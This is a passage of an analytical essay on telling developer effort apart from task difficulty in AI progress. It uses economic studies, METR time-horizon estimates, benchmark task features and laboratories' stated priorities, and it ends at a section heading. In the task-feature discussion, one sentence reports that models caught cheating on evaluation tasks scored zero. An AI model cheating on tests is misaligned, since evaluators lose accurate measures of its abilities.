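Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents of the Jones law of motion from Bloom's data on the American economy from 1948 to 2014. The exponent λ measures the return to research input, and β measures the rising difficulty of further progress. Productivity and research input rose together over this period, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is hard to tell from a regression which of them is affecting growth. The 67 yearly observations contained about as much information for separating β from λ as 3 independent ones.

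The estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a statistical test could not rule out that research input had no effect. The ratio λ/β was estimated more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only after Erdil and colleagues excluded negative values of λ. This dataset provides little evidence that research drives productivity, though a researcher may have good reasons to think it does.

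Computer chess gave a clearer result. Erdil and colleagues measured input as the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on their main testing platform. This number rose and fell instead of climbing steadily, which made the two exponents easier to separate. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. This λ implies that doubling the number of tests speeds up the engine's improvement by about 31%. The common shortcut of dividing the growth rate of output by that of input would have given λ/β = 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83, because the shortcut works best when both series grow steadily.

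They also estimated λ/β for four other kinds of software, which is about as close as their data come to a comparison between AI domains. In steady growth, λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. They measured input by counting the different people who published on each subject. The table's doubling times for the number of authors follow from their simple ratios of growth rates.

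| Domain | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled about every | Estimate of λ/β (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They improved less than half as fast as computer vision, but the number of people working on them grew far more slowly, and they improved more per doubling of researchers. If the figures are right, rapidly growing effort explains vision's lead.

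The evidence for this reversal is weak. The intervals for vision and SAT solvers overlap, and each row is based on a single average rate of progress. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. With so little data, the results also depend on the assumptions made before the calculation. Counting authors also has most of the weaknesses of counting papers.

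### Computing power as the input

Computing power has the advantage of being measurable in physical units. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computer use in five fields, then regressed performance on the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Observations | Variation explained |
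|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error lower by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | drilling success up 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Most rows use different units, so comparing them cannot show which field is easier. Chess and Go can be roughly compared because both use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Go programs improved by an average of 84 points a year and chess programs by 37.6. Computing power doubled every year for Go and grew by 38% a year for chess. Multiplying each growth rate by the gain per tenfold increase in computing power predicts about 74 points a year for Go and 34 for chess. Go's faster progress is therefore about what one would expect from its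 faster growth in computing power, with almost no difference in how easy the two games are.

Go was still harder than chess in that programs needed far more computing power to beat a champion. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much to beat Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. A domain can need much more computing power than another to reach human level and still gain just as much from each further tenfold increase.

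The regressions probably credit computing power with some improvements that had other causes. In 2006 a new search algorithm greatly strengthened Go programs while their computers were also improving. A regression with computing power as its only input cannot separate two causes that grow together. Only the oil analysis removed a time trend, which it did because drilling became harder each year as companies exhausted the easier sites.

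Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because engineers in these fields have tested it directly. America's weather agency, for example, can run a forecasting model for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Such a test shows that more computing helps, but not that it caused as much of the past improvement as the historical slope implies.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of developer effort. Chips became much cheaper over these decades, so a team with a fixed budget would have used more computing every year without working any harder. This matters less for comparisons within a single year, because everyone faces roughly the same prices.

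### Measuring investment in AI domains

The same approach could be applied to AI using figures for spending and compute in each domain. These could include spending on reinforcement-learning environments (simulated workplaces or programs in which a model practises tasks and is scored), payments to experts who write problems and answers, and the compute used to train robotics or biology models. The work on semiconductors and protein folding shows that such figures depend heavily on judgement.

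Most companies work on several domains at once, so estimating their effort in one domain requires dividing their budgets. Auditors can check a company's total research spending without confirming how it is divided between mathematics and coding. For semiconductor research, Bloom and colleagues divided spending by patents. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so the estimate of Intel's effort in later years depends heavily on the choice to use patents. An analyst might divide an AI laboratory's budget by job advertisements or by the number of training tasks in each domain, and the two methods could give quite different answers.

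Equal spending may also buy unequal amounts of work. A budget of $10 million pays for 400,000 hours of data writing at $25 an hour, but only 100,000 hours at the $100 that a specialist might charge. An analyst forecasting what a developer will get for its money should measure effort in dollars, but one studying the subject itself might prefer hours. Erdil and colleagues point out that large budgets can also raise the price of the inputs they buy. If laboratories compete for the same few chemists and double their pay, spending on chemistry doubles while the amount of data stays the same.

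Measuring effort in compute avoids the problem of wages, but it is unclear how to count training that several domains share. Suppose a developer pretrains a general model with 100 units of compute, then uses 1 more unit to teach it to control a robot. The robot's compute is 1 unit if the analyst counts only the specialised training, and 101 if the analyst also counts the pretraining. Compared with a language model that used 100 units, robotics has therefore received either a hundredth as much effort or slightly more effort than the language model. Both figures are correct, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether robotics lags for lack of effort.

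Published figures can also be scarce. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers from a long-running protein-folding contest and could extract computing figures for only 5 programs. One of the 5, for the first version of AlphaFold, was their own estimate, four times the computing used for a similar program. A regression on five points can fit closely, as this one did, and still provide little evidence about other domains.

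### Using changes in effort from outside

Even accurate spending figures would give the wrong value of λ if developers spend more on domains that look easy. Economists address this problem with an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that changes effort but is unrelated to ease and affects progress only through effort. They then estimate λ using only the variation in effort that the instrument caused.

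Suppose that a government chooses half of a large set of domains by lottery and doubles the effort on each. On average, the chosen domains are as easy as the rest. If they go on to progress 41% faster, the extra effort must be responsible, and λ = log 1.41 / log 2 = 0.5. More generally, if Z is the instrument,

λ = cov(log r, Z) / cov(log E, Z)

The formula works because log r = log θ + λ·log E. Z is unrelated to θ, so any covariance between Z and log r comes through effort. Dividing that covariance by the covariance between Z and log E gives λ.

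The instrument has to change effort noticeably. If the lottery raised effort by only 2%, a λ of 0.5 would make progress 1% faster, and a chance difference of another 1% in progress would double the estimate of λ. Even a strong instrument fails if it affects progress other than through effort, for instance by giving researchers better data along with more money.

Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for testing effort on Stockfish. They found none that had enough data and seemed clearly more plausible than assuming that effort did not respond to the engine's prospects. Chess programmers choose their own hours, so their effort seldom changes for reasons unrelated to chess.

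### Demand for new drugs

Economists have argued for decades about whether demand or difficulty determines where inventions appear. Jacob Schmookler stressed demand. His 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth* found that inventions and sales moved together, and argued that sales mostly moved first. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg replied that difficulty matters too, because demand can't produce an invention that the science of the time can't support. For example, people wanted cures for infectious diseases long before anyone knew what caused them.

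Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, built a model that includes both views. New drugs of type j appear at the rate

n_j = δ_j·z_j

where z_j is research spending and δ_j is the number of innovations per dollar. A low δ_j means that the science is difficult. Firms spend until further research no longer pays, and when interest rates are low the rate of innovation becomes proportional to δ_j times the size of the market. Demand and difficulty therefore both matter, and which of them explains more of the variation between drugs is a question for data.

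Comparing sales with inventions can't show whether larger markets lead to more new drugs, because better drugs also attract more customers. Acemoglu and Linn instead used the ageing of the American population. The large generation born after the Second World War was mostly under 30 in the 1970s and mostly between 30 and 60 in the next two decades. As it aged, the market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used in middle age grew, for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical science.

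They divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from 1996 to 1998 to find how much each age group spent on each category. They then estimated each category's potential market for every five-year period from 1970 to 2000, holding these spending patterns fixed and varying only the age groups' incomes. As a result, a successful drug could not enlarge its own measured market by winning new users. Fixed effects for each category removed lasting differences in scientific difficulty.

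A 1% increase in the potential market was followed by about 4% more approvals of non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6% more approvals of drugs with an entirely new active ingredient. The same 1% increase went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so innovation rose roughly in proportion to the actual market. The results mostly held when Acemoglu and Linn controlled for advances in biotechnology, which could have made drugs for middle-aged people easier to develop at the same time.

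*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* later estimated a much weaker response, with an elasticity well below one half, so a market 10% larger produces less than 5% more innovation. At the average market size, a new drug required an additional $1.8 billion in revenue. The paper mentions rising difficulty as one plausible reason for the weak response, as companies run out of easy discoveries and approval becomes more expensive. Schmookler was probably right that demand matters, but the size of its effect is still disputed, even for an industry with decades of approval records.

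These studies also do not estimate λ, because they relate market size to new drugs without measuring the research that connects them. If a market grows by 10% and approvals by 10%, the return to effort is about 1 if firms raised research by 10%, but only about 0.5 if they raised it by 20%. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Amy Finkelstein that measured something closer to effort. She examined three policy changes that made vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and found that companies started significantly more clinical trials for the affected diseases.

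The drug study also does not measure how much difficulty varies. Its method removes the lasting differences between categories without estimating them, so it cannot show whether antibiotics are twice as hard to develop as contraceptives or ten times as hard. An analyst comparing AI domains would want to estimate those differences, which requires data on effort in each domain.

### Wartime production

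*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) addresses a similar problem in manufacturing. The cost of many products falls as factories make more of them, which suggests that workers and managers learn from experience. But lower costs also attract buyers, which increases production. Costs may fall anyway because of general technical progress, and since total past output usually grows at a steady rate, a regression can rarely separate the effect of experience from that of time.

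The Second World War changed this pattern in the United States. The army had fewer than 190,000 men in September 1939 and more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The military bought weapons because it needed them in battle, whether or not they were getting cheaper. Orders then levelled off and fell, so output no longer rose in step with time.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, and cost data for more than 500 military products. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why the wartime record is useful. Ford began making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling even as monthly output dropped, which suggests accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

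In their data, experience and a general time trend each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. Attributing the whole fall to work on the product would therefore have overstated the effect of that work by a factor of about two. General progress lowered costs for products that had received little attention of their own, and shared pretraining might play a similar role in AI.

Experience also reduced costs steeply for some products and much less for others. This variation makes it risky to apply one value of λ to every AI domain, as the worked examples have done so far. The war may also have been an imperfect instrument. Lafond and colleagues argue that battlefield need drove the overall expansion, but they accept that the military may have considered cost when it divided orders between types of equipment. They also cannot separate the effect of practice on the factory floor from that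 of research that grew alongside production.

### Possible shocks in AI

Many of the most visible changes in AI effort are not valid instruments because progress caused them. For example, a successful product attracts investors by showing what is possible. Prize competitions are slightly better instruments, but their organisers have reason to choose problems that already look solvable.

Restrictions on the sale of advanced chips come closer to an outside shock to effort. The United States restricted exports to China in 2022 for military and political reasons that had little to do with how difficult each AI domain is. However, a chip shortage affects all of a developer's domains together. An analyst could check whether the domains that need the most computing slowed down most, compared with the same domains at developers outside China. This comparison would mislead if Chinese laboratories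 gave their remaining chips to the domains they thought most promising, because effort would again depend on how easy each domain is.

Emergencies can direct effort at one domain. The COVID-19 pandemic led many researchers to work on software that reads chest scans, and a war can suddenly increase demand for autonomous drones. Both also generate new scans or flight recordings, so the data grows along with the effort. If the analyst credits all later progress to staff and money, the estimate of λ will be too high. One shock to one domain also provides only one comparison, whereas the wartime study could draw on hundreds of products.

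Ageing populations increase demand for robots that can help with care at home, just as they changed the market for drugs. But populations age slowly. Acemoglu and Linn had thirty years of data, while a typical AI benchmark remains useful for only a few years, and the change in demand over that time would be too small to stand out.

A health insurer's decision to pay for automated reading of one kind of scan, but not another, would resemble the vaccine policies that Finkelstein studied. The decision could serve as an instrument for developer effort if budgets or an administrative deadline determined it. But insurers may well wait until the software performs well, in which case progress would have caused the payment. The analyst would need to check the records of the decision before using it as an instrument.

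Allocating funding at random would avoid most of these problems. A funder with more good proposals than it can fund could choose among them by lottery and compare progress in the winning and losing domains. The grants would have to be large relative to the work already under way, which makes the design impractical for coding and much more promising for domains that few developers have worked on.

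## Human completion time and task features as measures of difficulty

An analyst who counts papers or dollars estimates effort first and attributes the remaining differences in progress to ease. An analyst can instead measure the difficulty of tasks first and see what differences it leaves unexplained. If a model does better in one domain than in another on tasks of equal difficulty, developers have probably worked harder on the first domain. This approach requires no budgets or publication records, but the measure of difficulty must mean the same thing in every domain. The usual candidate is the time a skilled person takes to complete the task.

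### The logistic model

METR relates a model's chance of success, p, to a task's human time, t, through a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = k·(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. On the right, h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. The slope k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the software and research tasks that METR first used, k averaged about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with this slope and a horizon of one hour would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

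For its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR applied the curve to nine existing benchmarks, whose raw scores are not directly comparable. When results were available for individual tasks or difficulty levels, the researchers estimated both h and k. When only an overall score was available, they assumed k was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

### A gap in level and a gap in rate

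Time horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew more slowly, doubling about once every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year).

A 40- to 100-fold gap in time horizon is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the horizon for computer use doubles every four months, it would take 21 to 27 months to reach software's current horizon, which fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. If both horizons keep doubling at that pace, the gap will stay at about two years.

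If r = θ·E^λ, equal rates mean that θ·E^λ is now about the same in both domains. The gap in level comes from earlier years, and effort could explain it if developers began serious work on computer use two years later. Difficulty could also explain it if a single weakness makes most attempts fail. OSWorld, the paper that introduced the computer-use benchmark, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. But METR doubts that inaccurate clicks explain the similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page instead of looking at the screen.

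The gap could also come from measuring tasks in human time. If people were ten times slower at every computer-use task and the models stayed the same, the models' horizons would be ten times longer, but their doubling time would not change. A constant distortion in human time can therefore create a gap in horizon length without affecting doubling time, so rates are better evidence about developer effort and intrinsic difficulty.

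If the time horizon on software tasks doubles every four months, it is growing five times as fast as the horizon for Tesla's driving software. Greater effort, greater ease or faster growth in effort could each produce such a gap. The Tesla figure is weak evidence about driving in general, though. METR took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a driver has to take over, from surveys and tracking apps, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate and are m minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/m), which falls to 50% at about 0.69m. Drivers may have used the software only where they expected it to work. A bigger problem, according to METR, is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. The leading system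 may therefore have improved at a different rate from Tesla's.

### Estimated times and assumed slopes

Many of the human times in the comparison were estimates. For a set of mathematics problems, one of the researchers timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, he used about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews.

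The mock mathematics contest required even more assumptions. It has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. That implies about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. To account for people who fail, METR then divided these times by assumed success rates of 98% on the first question and 10% on the last, so the last question counts as about four hours of work. Most of the range in "human time" on this benchmark therefore comes from these assumed success rates.

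When a model improves, log₂ h rises by the gain in log-odds divided by the assumed slope k, so if k is too low, the same improvement in scores looks like more doublings of the horizon. METR saw this on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope was much steeper than 0.6 and the approximate method exaggerated the horizon's growth. For OSWorld, the researchers' top priority for data collection was success rates on individual tasks.

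Later evidence suggests that slopes vary widely. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge the answers of 41 models to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. When human time rose tenfold, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27, which makes k about 0.08. The slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero in roughly half of the job families. METR had excluded benchmarks where k was below 0.25 for most models, because a time horizon means little if longer tasks are hardly any harder. Errors in the human times could explain part of the flatness, since they were reported by workers rather than measured.

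Mertens and colleagues still calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, at the fast end of existing estimates. Success on tasks lasting an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. This is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds over 15 months, and the number of doublings it represents depends on k.

| Slope k | Doublings in 15 months | Doubling time |
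|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5.4 | 2.8 months |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 8.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 20 months |

Depending on the slope of the curve, the same ten-point improvement could put office work level with the fastest domains in the July 2025 comparison or level with Tesla. An analyst who attributed the difference between 2.8 and 20 months to developer effort would be wrong, because it comes from the slope. Comparing rates across domains therefore requires measuring the slope for each one, and success rate is a better basis for comparison where the curve is nearly flat.

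### Newer measurements in software and computer use

METR (2026) has since enlarged its set of software tasks. Combined with older estimates for the earliest models, the new results gave the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. Recent growth has been faster. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimates that horizons grew about sixfold over the previous nine months, doubling every three and a half months. Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. In the same note, METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes it difficult to tell whether the gap between software and slower domains is still growing.

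Even within software, equal multiples of human time represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted success on unseen tasks better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If other domains have similar flat stretches in different places, progress in a domain could appear to speed up only because its AI systems had reached a flat stretch.

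Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking whether human time predicts success at all and whether the relationship stays the same along the scale. They also point out that one can plot a model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. This avoids the flat stretch but loses the unit that made different domains comparable.

For computer use, scores on the original OSWorld have risen from a little over 40% to between 79% and 83%. With a slope of 0.6, this would add about three doublings to the horizon. A harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), contains 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts spread over several programs. The best system completed 20.6% of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no system shown completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Since success was below 50% even on the shortest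 tasks, estimating an ordinary time horizon from this benchmark would require extrapolation. Computer use also looks much more advanced on the original version than on the new one, so part of any gap between domains depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose.

### Tasks that are quick for people and hard for models

Human completion time includes the minutes a person spends on a task but not the years they have already spent seeing, reading and handling objects. A task can therefore take people little time because they have had so much practice. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

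In *OSWorld 2.0*, the time people need for a task predicted its difficulty for agents to some extent. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the tested agents, compared with 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. Only 11.1% of the tasks under half an hour were easy, though the thresholds for "easy" and "hard" are arbitrary. Short tasks were still difficult when they required quick reactions or checking a picture or video. One task involves booking travel while an advertisement moves around the screen. A person closes the advertisement without much thought, but the agent works from still screenshots, and the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks on it.

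Other measures of length can be even worse at predicting difficulty. On a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR considers that figure a poor measure of ability because a person can skip through an hour-long video and find the answer quickly. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, better-paid jobs were not significantly harder for OpenAI's o1.

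These examples weaken the inference that a short time horizon reflects a lack of developer effort. Computer use may lag software because developers worked on it less, or because people are unusually quick at it. Analysts can't use human completion time to tell these explanations apart unless they have some other reason to think it relates to machine difficulty in the same way in both domains.

### Regression to the mean

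Readers of an early version of METR's comparison noticed that domains with shorter horizons had been growing faster. Neglected domains could be catching up as developers turn to them, but measurement error could also produce this pattern through regression to the mean. If the first estimate of a domain's horizon is too low by chance, its later growth looks too fast, and an overestimate makes it look too slow.

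For example, suppose that every domain truly gains three doublings a year. Their true starting levels differ with a standard deviation of 2 doublings, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the first measurement enters the starting level with a plus sign and the growth with a minus sign. A regression of growth on the measured starting level therefore has a slope of

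−1² / (2² + 1²) = −0.2

A domain measured at 5 doublings below the average would appear to gain one extra doubling in the year, so its doubling time would seem to be three months instead of the true four. Over two years, the same error would shorten the apparent doubling time less, to 3.4 months.

Regression to the mean can make growth look faster than it was in domains that started low. A longer record helps reduce this bias, as does using one set of results to identify those domains and another to measure their growth. METR fitted trends through several leading models, which reduces the influence of one unlucky result. But the comparison had too few domains with short horizons to show whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate. Computer use started very low and grew at about the same pace as software, so it shows little sign of catching up, even though regression to the mean would,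 if anything, have exaggerated its growth.

### What makes tasks of equal length unequal

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated attempts by the same system at the same task and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. A statistical model based only on human time predicted about 60%.

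This variation also makes it harder to say why success falls as tasks get longer. Errors may accumulate as an agent works, or a larger share of long tasks may be ones the agent could never do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a curve fitted across tasks cannot distinguish these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs of the same task.

To find out which features account for the differences, a researcher in 2026 placed GPT-5.4 inside the software environment of each of METR's longer tasks and had it grade about 25 features, most of them as present or absent. These included whether the task resembled a model's likely training data, whether an agent could easily check its own score and whether the task needed new ideas. For each task, the researcher then calculated how far the success rates of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) differed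 from the rates their time-horizon curves predicted. Higher success than predicted on tasks that resembled training data would suggest that preparation explained some of the variation that human completion time did not.

The result was mostly null. The three features the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, and one pointed in the wrong direction. Among the wider set, the only feature with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures.

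The researcher still believes models have uneven strengths and mostly blames the data and the method for not showing this. All the tasks were software, machine learning or cybersecurity problems that a computer could grade, so they may have been too similar for the features to matter. The human times were imprecise, and some tasks relied on websites that had changed since people attempted them. Models caught cheating scored zero, even on tasks they might have solved honestly. Several causes may also act together in ways that are hard to separate.

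The grading may also have been unreliable. GPT-5.4 graded the tasks from only what an agent would see, without a reference solution, and the researcher checked few of its answers. Suppose half the tasks have a feature that raises success by 10 percentage points, and the grader mislabels one task in five. The measured difference would shrink to 6 points, which would be easy to miss in a small set of tasks. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that preparation doesn't matter.

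A much larger study, Al-Haque and Johnson's (2026) *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, found that task features predict success well. It covered 45,769 tasks in which an agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B tried to fix faults in software. The study described each task with 54 features that a program could calculate from the correct solution, the repository (the software's full set of files) and the wording of the request. A statistical model then used these features to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed. For a random pair of one solved and one unsolved task, this statistical model gave the solved task the higher chance of success 86.3% of the time.

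The strongest predictors were the number of lines the correct solution deleted, the number of separate places it changed and how far apart they were. The size and layout of the repository also mattered. Features of the wording added almost nothing overall, though they mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) similarly finds that adding information about the repository, the tests and the correct solution predicts difficulty better than the problem statement alone.

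These findings do not contradict the null result. Al-Haque and Johnson predicted success, while the analysis with GPT-5.4 tried to predict the variation in success that human time did not explain. A repair scattered over many files probably takes people longer too, so Al-Haque and Johnson's predictors may partly reflect human time. Their study also had far more tasks and did not depend on an AI system's assessment of them.

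The larger study also has trouble separating effort from ease. Its tasks came from 1,553 repositories, with an average of 29 tasks per repository, and the researchers divided individual tasks at random between training and testing. Their statistical model could therefore have learned to recognise repositories whose faults the agent usually fixed. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that Qwen may have seen some of this public code during pretraining, which could raise its success rate on that code and make familiar repositories look easy.

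Even a reliable measure of a model's familiarity with a task would not show how much effort the developer had made, because a model can also be familiar with a task because data on it is plentiful. Giving all models the same training on a task before comparing them would reduce the differences in familiarity, whatever their source.

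## Comparing laboratories that have different priorities

Intrinsic difficulty is a property of the domain, so laboratories working on the same domain at the same time face roughly the same difficulty. If a laboratory that prioritises coding takes a lead over its rivals in coding but not in mathematics, the difficulty of coding cannot explain the lead, and the laboratory's own effort probably does. An analyst can look for this pattern in public benchmark scores without knowing anyone's budget, but needs separate evidence of each laboratory's priorities.

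### A worked example

Suppose that laboratory A prioritises coding and laboratory B does not. Over a year, A gains 30 points in coding and 10 in mathematics, while B gains 20 and 15. The 10-point difference in coding probably understates the effect of A's priority, because A's smaller gain in mathematics suggests that it was making slower progress in general.

Economists correct for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. B gained 5 points more in coding than in mathematics. If A had done the same, its 10 points in mathematics would have come with 15 in coding. It gained 30, so the estimated effect of its priority is

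(30 − 10) − (20 − 15) = 15 points.

This assumes that A, without its priority, would have had the same 5-point difference between the domains as B. The estimate also leaves out any effort that both laboratories made.

| Situation | A's gains (coding, mathematics) | B's gains (coding, mathematics) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A prioritises coding | 30, 10 | 20, 15 | 15 |
| Both add the same coding effort, worth 10 points | 40, 10 | 30, 15 | 15 |
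| B copies A's priority and gets the same benefit | 30, 10 | 35, 15 | 0 |

In the last row, prioritizing coding added 15 points at both laboratories, yet the estimate is zero. An estimate of 15 is equally consistent with effort having produced half of A's coding gain or all of it.

The formula r = θ·E^λ gives the same result in terms of ratios. Both laboratories face the same θ in each domain, so ease cancels:

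(r_A,coding / r_A,maths) / (r_B,coding / r_B,maths) = (e_A / e_B)^λ

Here e is a laboratory's coding effort divided by its mathematics effort. Using the points gained as rates makes the left side 3 / 1.33, or 2.25. If e_A is four times e_B, λ is about 0.58, and if it is ten times e_B, λ is about 0.35. If laboratories published how they divide their budgets, researchers could use this comparison to estimate the unknown return to effort, but not the relative ease of coding and mathematics, because θ is no longer in the equation.

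### What laboratories have said

Laboratories sometimes state their priorities. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, its February 2025 announcement of a new model, Anthropic wrote that it had optimised "somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its focus to the tasks businesses bring to its models. It also reported the best score to date on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a review from the time, similarly described the model as especially good at coding but less of a reasoning model than its rivals from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

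Epoch AI, an organisation that collects and analyses benchmark results, has made a more systematic check possible. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, C, for general capability. The predicted score on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C − D_b)))

where D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. For the indices in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the organisation keeps the difficulties and slopes but estimates C again from the benchmarks of one domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

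The results match Anthropic's description. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models, including recent ones, did better in software than their general index predicts, and that Claude models did worse in mathematics. By May 2026 the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. One point is less than a month of progress, since the highest general index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI.

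These indices have the same limitation as the worked example. Epoch scales each domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so an analyst can tell that Claude is relatively strong in software but not whether software has progressed faster than mathematics.

Users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another," and that most of the effort had gone into reasoning, coding and engineering.

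The scores partly fit this account. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 99% on a mathematics contest, against 96% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On an index of coding tests, it tied with Gemini at 62, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 60. OpenAI's priority had therefore brought it level with Google in coding. The evidence for the decline in writing is users' complaints and Altman's admission. A difference-in-differences estimate would also need writing scores from a laboratory that had not neglected writing.

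Both companies made these statements after training, when they knew their models' weak points. Anthropic may have played down competition mathematics partly because its model was not the best at it. Plans announced before training are better evidence, and two became public in 2026. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (March 2026) reports that OpenAI would concentrate on coding and business customers. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* describes a similar decision at Google and says that OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other models.

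An analyst could now check whether later OpenAI and Google models gain more in coding, relative to mathematics, than models from laboratories that did not change their priorities. Anthropic would be a poor comparison because it already prioritises coding. As more laboratories prioritise coding, the situation approaches the last row of the table, where the estimate falls to zero because every laboratory is making the effort.

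The leading laboratories' best models have also become hard to tell apart in overall performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI are within 22 points of each other on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. A model with a 22-point lead over another would win about 53% of the votes between them.

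### The component that resembled Claude

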